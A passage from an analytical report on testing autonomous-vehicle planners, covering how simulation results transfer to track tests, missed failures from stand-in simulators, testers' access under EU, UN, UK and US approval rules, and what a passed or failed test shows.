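In track tests of cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 percent of runs were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. For cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3 percent of runs were safe. Fremont and colleagues describe these figures as shares of test cases, but they are shares of runs, and the 62.5 percent comes from only two cases.

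The track tests included cases that were safe in simulation, which provides a base rate that many transfer studies lack. On the track, 63 percent of runs were unsafe when the simulator had predicted danger, compared with 7 percent when it hadn't. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. Runs of the same case aren't fully independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker, but the simulator clearly helped predict which runs would be unsafe at this junction.

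Simulation was much less informative about individual runs. In one case, the closest distance to the pedestrian dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. In the worst mismatch, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy when the simulator had predicted 5.85 metres. Part of this variation comes from the track equipment. The dummy's platform couldn't start automatically, so a person started it by hand when a countdown ended. GPS errors also shifted the car's starting point, and Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation.

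To separate such errors from errors in the simulator, the researchers took measurements from four track runs and used them to re-simulate each run five times. The largest gap between the real and simulated paths was still 5 to 11 metres or seconds. Repeated simulations of the same run differed from one another by 1 to 4 metres or seconds. LGSVL gives the same output every time, so that variation came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator.

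Based on Apollo's logs, four of the six unsafe runs appear to have been planning failures, in which the car kept switching between yielding and going first. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Only the run that ended in a collision began with a failure to detect the pedestrian. Scenarios that expose a planner's tendency to switch between decisions may transfer better than ones that depend on the exact look of a sensor image, but six runs are too few to establish this.

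Newer physical tests add detail about causes more than they add transfer rates. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and compared four set-ups:

- Simulation only.
- A real car that receives simulated sensor data.
- A real car whose real sensor data includes simulated obstacles.
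- A real car with real obstacles.

In a study of a model car driving a 4-metre loop, errors in simulated perception changed the car's behaviour more than errors in simulated steering and acceleration did. Adding virtual obstacles to real sensor data reproduced real failures best. Driving this loop doesn't put much strain on the car's tyres or brakes, so the study may understate how much vehicle physics matters at road speed.

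*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes tests of a Tesla Model 3 and a Lincoln MKZ at Mcity, a test track in Michigan. The tests were meant to show that the procedure works with real cars, not to produce comprehensive results, so they don't provide a rate to compare with the one from GoMentum.

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares real and simulated stunts such as the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to face forwards. The real car performed the same rotation as the simulated one, but the comparison exposed a defect that neither set of data revealed alone. For safety, the researchers used the simulator to choose where real trials would be least risky. This is sensible, but it means that real trials provide the least evidence about the conditions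 in which the simulator predicts a crash.

### False alarms and missed failures

A simulator can produce a failure that wouldn't happen in reality, or miss one that would. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call these "false alarms" and "false confidence". Their review covers 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 of them report more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor accuracy together with safety outcomes, and even combining measurements doesn't establish which discrepancies change a test's result.

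A stand-in simulator can produce both false alarms and misses. Across the same 400 scenarios, PreScan has 229 violations and Pro-SiVIC has 116. If PreScan stands in for Pro-SiVIC, 151 of PreScan's violations are false alarms, and it misses 38 of Pro-SiVIC's, about a third.

False alarms mainly waste effort. At GoMentum, about eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment and another half-day on roughly 25 runs. An engineer may also try to fix a fault the planner doesn't have and make it drive worse in ordinary traffic. But false alarms are easy to discover, because the crash doesn't happen when someone reruns the scenario.

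Failures that the simulator misses are harder to discover, because nobody has a reason to rerun a scenario that looked safe. There can also be many of them, since most scenarios are safe in simulation. About 26 of the 1,294 simulated cases in the GoMentum study were unsafe. If 62.5 percent of those were also unsafe on the track, the simulator would have found about 16 real failures. If 1 percent of the other 1,268 cases were unsafe on the track, it would have missed about 13. The study's five track runs of clearly safe cases are too few to rule out a rate of 1 percent.

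Methods that reduce false alarms can miss more real failures, and vice versa. Suppose each of two simulators independently reproduces 80 percent of a planner's real failures. Keeping only failures that appear in both simulators retains 64 percent of the real ones, while keeping those that appear in either retains 96 percent but lets in more false alarms. MultiSim uses the stricter rule, which suits a developer who wants a short list of faults to fix. For a safety assessment, failures that appear in only one simulator are good candidates for a track test.

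Koren and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method. Some failures in the high-fidelity simulator may have no counterpart in the low-fidelity one, and a search that starts from low-fidelity crashes is less likely to find them. They accept this because they want to find one likely and instructive failure, but they warn that the same bias could badly distort an estimate of how often the system fails.

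The only direct way to guard against missed failures is to use some of the expensive tests on scenarios classed as safe with the stand-in. Fremont and colleagues used 15 of their 23 track runs for such scenarios, and one of those runs produced the near miss at 1.94 metres.

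## What outside testers of a commercial driving system can see

Baidu publishes Apollo's source code, so Fremont and colleagues could run it in simulation and on a test track and then read its logs. Outside testers of a commercial driving system get only what the law or a contract provides. European law gives official testers documents, a car to test and wide freedom to choose the tests, but not source code, network weights or the right to run thousands of simulations. Nearly every search method described so far needs at least one of those last three.

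### Type approval in the European Union

In the EU, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. The authority can do the testing itself or use a technical service, an outside organisation that tests on its behalf.

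The manufacturer first gives the testers a description of the system's functions, a list of its inputs and how each affects the driving, the signals that pass between its units, and an outline of the software, which can be a block diagram. The manufacturer can keep more sensitive material, such as the hazard analysis and detailed validation results, but must open it for inspection, for example at its engineering offices. Neither group of documents includes source code or network weights.

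The manufacturer may also submit simulation results, though these alone are never enough for approval. A "simulation handbook" submitted with them documents the simulator's assumptions, its limits and how well it matches physical tests. The authority assesses the handbook and may run physical tests to check it, but no provision gives testers the right to run their own scenarios in the manufacturer's simulator.

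Testers can do more on the track. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests, which includes cut-ins, stationary obstacles and crossing pedestrians. It chooses the speeds and positions, and it can add any scenario within the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer intends it to drive. A tester could therefore take a cut-in found on a surrogate and try it on the real car. The authority also simulates a fault in a single unit by feeding in the signals that the broken unit would produce, and checks how the system reacts. This is slightly more than black-box access, since the tester can interfere with one part of the system and watch the rest.

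*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left these access rules unchanged but added separate tests for self-parking cars. For these tests, the manufacturer selects the relevant scenarios from a fixed list, and the authority sets the pass criteria and can add scenarios.

Under the EU rules, once a system is approved, the manufacturer must report serious crashes without delay and submit a yearly safety report, and authorities can request the data behind both. The car must log events such as emergency manoeuvres and collisions, with the time, place, reason and software version. The required log doesn't include the objects the car detected or the plans it considered. Kim and colleagues needed such internal records to explain why Apollo got stuck at stop signs. A car that waits forever might not produce a log entry.

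### When EU law expects the car to avoid a crash

The regulation also settles which cut-in collisions the system has to avoid. It must avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres into the lane, exceeds

v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2.

Here v is the closing speed, β the maximum braking (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ the delay before braking starts (0.1 seconds) and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 0.83 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.08 seconds. If a slower car cuts in 15 metres ahead, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds, so the system must avoid a collision. If the car cuts in 8 metres ahead, the time is 0.8 seconds and the requirement does not apply. The other road user must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

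This is stricter than the reference driver that Xiao and colleagues used to judge crashes, which reacts more slowly and would hit the car at 15 metres. A crash that they excuse can therefore still be a failure under EU law.

### The UN regulation

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported in June that a UN forum had adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. But the part on vehicle approval, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the underlying treaty's member countries on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

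According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN text relies less on fixed tests and pass criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after launch, and a safety case. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The assessor examines the manufacturer's own testing and then runs confirmatory tests.

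How much freedom assessors have in those tests depends partly on guidance that was still under discussion in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises two proposals. The European Commission's would let assessors choose scenarios based on the claims in the safety case and run them in simulation, which could give testers the simulator access that the EU regulation doesn't guarantee. SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed letting assessors point out missing scenarios and ask the manufacturer for more test evidence, under protocols that both sides agree on.

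Another SAE proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, describes confirmatory testing as a check on the accuracy of the manufacturer's tests. If assessors mostly repeat the manufacturer's scenarios, they may catch false reporting or a poor simulator, but they won't find failures that those scenarios don't trigger.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes that the manufacturer repeat any test the system appears to have failed. If the system fails again, the manufacturer develops a remedy, and if it passes, the two sides discuss the difference. But a single pass is weak grounds for dismissing a failure, because runs of the same case can differ widely, as the GoMentum track tests showed. If a fault causes a crash in 60 percent of runs, a single repeat will miss it 40 percent of the time.

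According to GlobalAutoRegs, the forum's technical working group submitted a guidance document to the November 2026 session, so the final wording may differ from these proposals.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. Officials can demand information from the companies responsible for authorised vehicles, require interviews, and search premises with a warrant. But the Act leaves the technical requirements for authorisation to secondary rules, so it doesn't specify which tests a vehicle must pass, who chooses the scenarios, or whether testers can use the company's simulator.

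In 2025, the government said it planned to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027. The regulatory news site IGARR reports on rules that allow only authorised vehicles to be marketed as self-driving. These rules protect buyers from misleading advertising but give testers no extra access.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, says the US has no federal regulation specifically for automated driving systems. So no federal authority has to test the driving system before sale, and the company chooses its own scenarios. The UN also has a companion text for countries without type approval, but it wouldn't change US law automatically, and Sidley's lawyers think the US almost certainly won't adopt it as regulation.

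The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA (2026), asked for public comments on that text, partly to inform possible domestic rules. For now, the agency mostly gets access after something has gone wrong. It collects crash reports, and in 2026 it sought to renew that programme for three years with lighter reporting requirements. It can also demand company records and inspect vehicles in a defect investigation.

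### Four positions, and the methods they permit

A tester's options depend on both what they can see and how many tests they can run. The table has two cases for independent researchers, a purchased car and an open-source stack, because these allow very different tests.

| Tester | What they see | Tests they can run | Methods open to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Code, weights, full logs and earlier versions | As many as the computing budget allows | All of them |
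| Appointed tester on site | Documents, hazard analysis and validation results | Dozens on a track, more if the company shares its simulator | Tests aimed at weak points in the documents, simulated faults, transferred scenarios |
| Contractor who submits scenarios | Whatever results the company returns | A fixed number of simulations | Transferred scenarios, or black-box search if the results include a graded score |
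| Researcher with a purchased car | The car's behaviour | A few on a track | Transferred scenarios and simple physical tests |
| Researcher with an open-source stack | Everything, but for a different system | As many as the computing budget allows | All of them on that stack, then transfer |

An appointed tester who has only a track can't run a normal search. At GoMentum's pace of about 25 runs per half-day, the 75 queries that AdvSim used for a single scene would take a day and a half. The tester has to find promising scenarios elsewhere and use the track to confirm them, so transfer matters more to the tester than to the developer.

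The contractor can use Bayesian optimization if the company reports the car's closest distance to other objects as well as whether it crashed, and if the contractor can submit scenarios in several rounds instead of one batch.

When the number of runs is limited, transfer can also find far more failures than direct search, even though direct search finds more per scene. Suppose the contractor may run 300 simulations. At AdvSim's rates for PLT, searching four scenes directly, with 75 queries each, would produce less than one extra crash on average (4 × 19.5 percent). Replaying 300 of P3's scenarios would produce about 30 (300 × 10.1 percent). A sensible contractor would probably replay a varied set first, then use the remaining runs to search around the near misses.

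A researcher who buys a car tests the actual product, but a software update can change it between test days. Companies generally don't sell their robotaxis, so researchers can't test those this way. They can still use open-source stacks to decide what to test. For example, a researcher needs only two cardboard boxes and a closed road to check a commercial car for the roadside-box fault that Apollo and Autoware share.

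### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query an AI system. White-box access lets them mount stronger attacks, examine how the model reaches its outputs, and retrain it to see what changes. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results. These help auditors decide what to test and judge how the developer built the system.

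Casper and colleagues add that tests based only on queries can mislead, can't examine components separately, and give little help in fixing a failure. They conclude that an audit report should state what access the auditors had, because readers need this to interpret the results.

Much of their evidence comes from language models and image classifiers, and the driving experiments support only some of their arguments. The argument about diagnosis holds up well, since tracing Apollo's stop-sign fault required internal records and source code. Retraining also showed that a driver could learn to avoid the crashes in SafeBench's Vehicle Passing scenarios.

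There is much less evidence that having the weights makes attacks stronger. In the KING experiment, adding the planner's own gradient brought no improvement. The clearest benefit of having the weights was in computing time, which Seyam and colleagues expected to save by copying the planning head.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. It argues that such access yields concrete evidence about the specific system, works for any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than stronger access. It also assumes that auditors can easily query an AI system many times and that the results will match the system's behaviour in practice.

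Testers can run thousands of scenarios in a simulator, but the results may not match how the car behaves on the road. Track tests use the real car, but there are never many of them. An approval authority may therefore lack even the black-box access that *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes as a starting point. Permission to run its own scenarios in the company's simulator would probably help such an authority more than access to the planner's weights. It could then search directly for scenarios that make the planner fail and check the worst ones on the track.

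### Why companies refuse, and what they could offer instead

The most obvious reason to refuse access is to protect trade secrets. Code and weights take years to develop, and a company can't undo a leak to a competitor. The EU regulation addresses this concern by letting manufacturers keep their confidential analysis on their own premises.

Security is also a serious reason to keep a planner's weights secret, at least for attacks on camera images. In *Off the Rails*, image patterns made with a planner's own weights did far more damage than patterns made for a related planner, so secrecy would have prevented most of the damage. Secrecy offers less protection against dangerous traffic manoeuvres, since *Challenger* found those without using any planner in its search.

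Companies also have reason to keep their internal test scenarios private, because passing a test means little if suppliers or competitors have tuned their systems to it. Testers have the same reason to hide their scenarios from the company. A contractor who sends scenarios to a company's computers should assume the company will keep them, and should hold some back for testing the next version.

Several arrangements fall between full access and none. A company could let testers run their own scenarios on a locked computer at its offices and take away only the results. This would give them black-box access while the code stayed in the building. The computer could also return the gradient of the danger score, so that testers could run a gradient search without seeing the weights. Someone with enough of these outputs might be able to build a copy of the planner, so the company would probably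 limit how many it gives out.

The company could also supply a surrogate, such as a smaller network trained to imitate its planner. Testers could search it for failures on their own computers, then try the scenarios they find on the real system. But they would need to check the surrogate themselves, because even an honestly made one can miss many failures, as those built by Seyam and colleagues did. Testers should reserve some runs on the real system for scenarios chosen without the surrogate.

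### A crash is stronger evidence than a pass

Suppose a tester uses an open-source planner to find a dangerous cut-in, then tries it on a commercial car, and the car crashes. If the car could have avoided the collision, it has a fault, even if the open-source planner is a poor surrogate for the car's own and the tester tried 500 harmless scenarios first. The tester still wouldn't know how often the fault would cause trouble in traffic. If the crash happened in simulation, someone would also have to confirm it on the real car.

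If the car passes, the quality of the surrogate matters a great deal. Take an invented surrogate with a recall of 60 percent, meaning that a search on it produces a scenario that exposes 60 percent of the car's faults. Before the test, the tester thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the car has a particular fault. If it does, the car will still pass 40 percent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the fault is there is

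(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) = 0.09.

The pass has reduced the tester's estimate from 20 to 9 percent, whereas a crash would have raised it to 100. The result depends on the recall:

| Recall of the surrogate | Chance of the fault after a pass | Chance of the fault after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 100% |
| 60% | 9% | 100% |
| 90% | 2% | 100% |

Searching again with the same surrogate helps little, because it will tend to miss the same faults. A second surrogate with 60 percent recall would reduce the 9 percent to 4 percent, but only if its misses were independent of the first one's, which they probably wouldn't be if the two had similar designs.

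Fixing the failures that testers find can make a later pass look more reassuring than it should. Suppose the car has 100 faults and the transferred scenarios expose 60 of them. The company fixes all 60, and the car then passes every scenario. The other 40 faults remain, and rerunning the same scenarios will not reveal them.

An outside tester usually doesn't know the recall either. Measuring it requires finding failures of the real system without using the surrogate, then checking how many of them the surrogate would have found. If the car fails in 1 percent of random scenarios, it takes about 3,000 runs to collect 30 failures, and a recall of 60 percent estimated from those has a standard error of 9 percentage points. A developer can do those runs in simulation, but on a track they would take 120 half-days at GoMentum's pace. Outside testers therefore rely most on transfer but are least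 able to measure how much evidence a pass provides.

If a car gets through 300 randomly chosen scenarios without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate in that kind of scenario is below 1 percent. Transferred scenarios don't support this calculation, because the tester picked them for their effect on a different system.

But random testing can't come close to demonstrating the safety levels that regulators have in mind. The European Commission suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible target. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system meets it would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, the most a manufacturer can register per type each year under the EU's small-series scheme, would have to drive day and night for more than two years to accumulate those hours.
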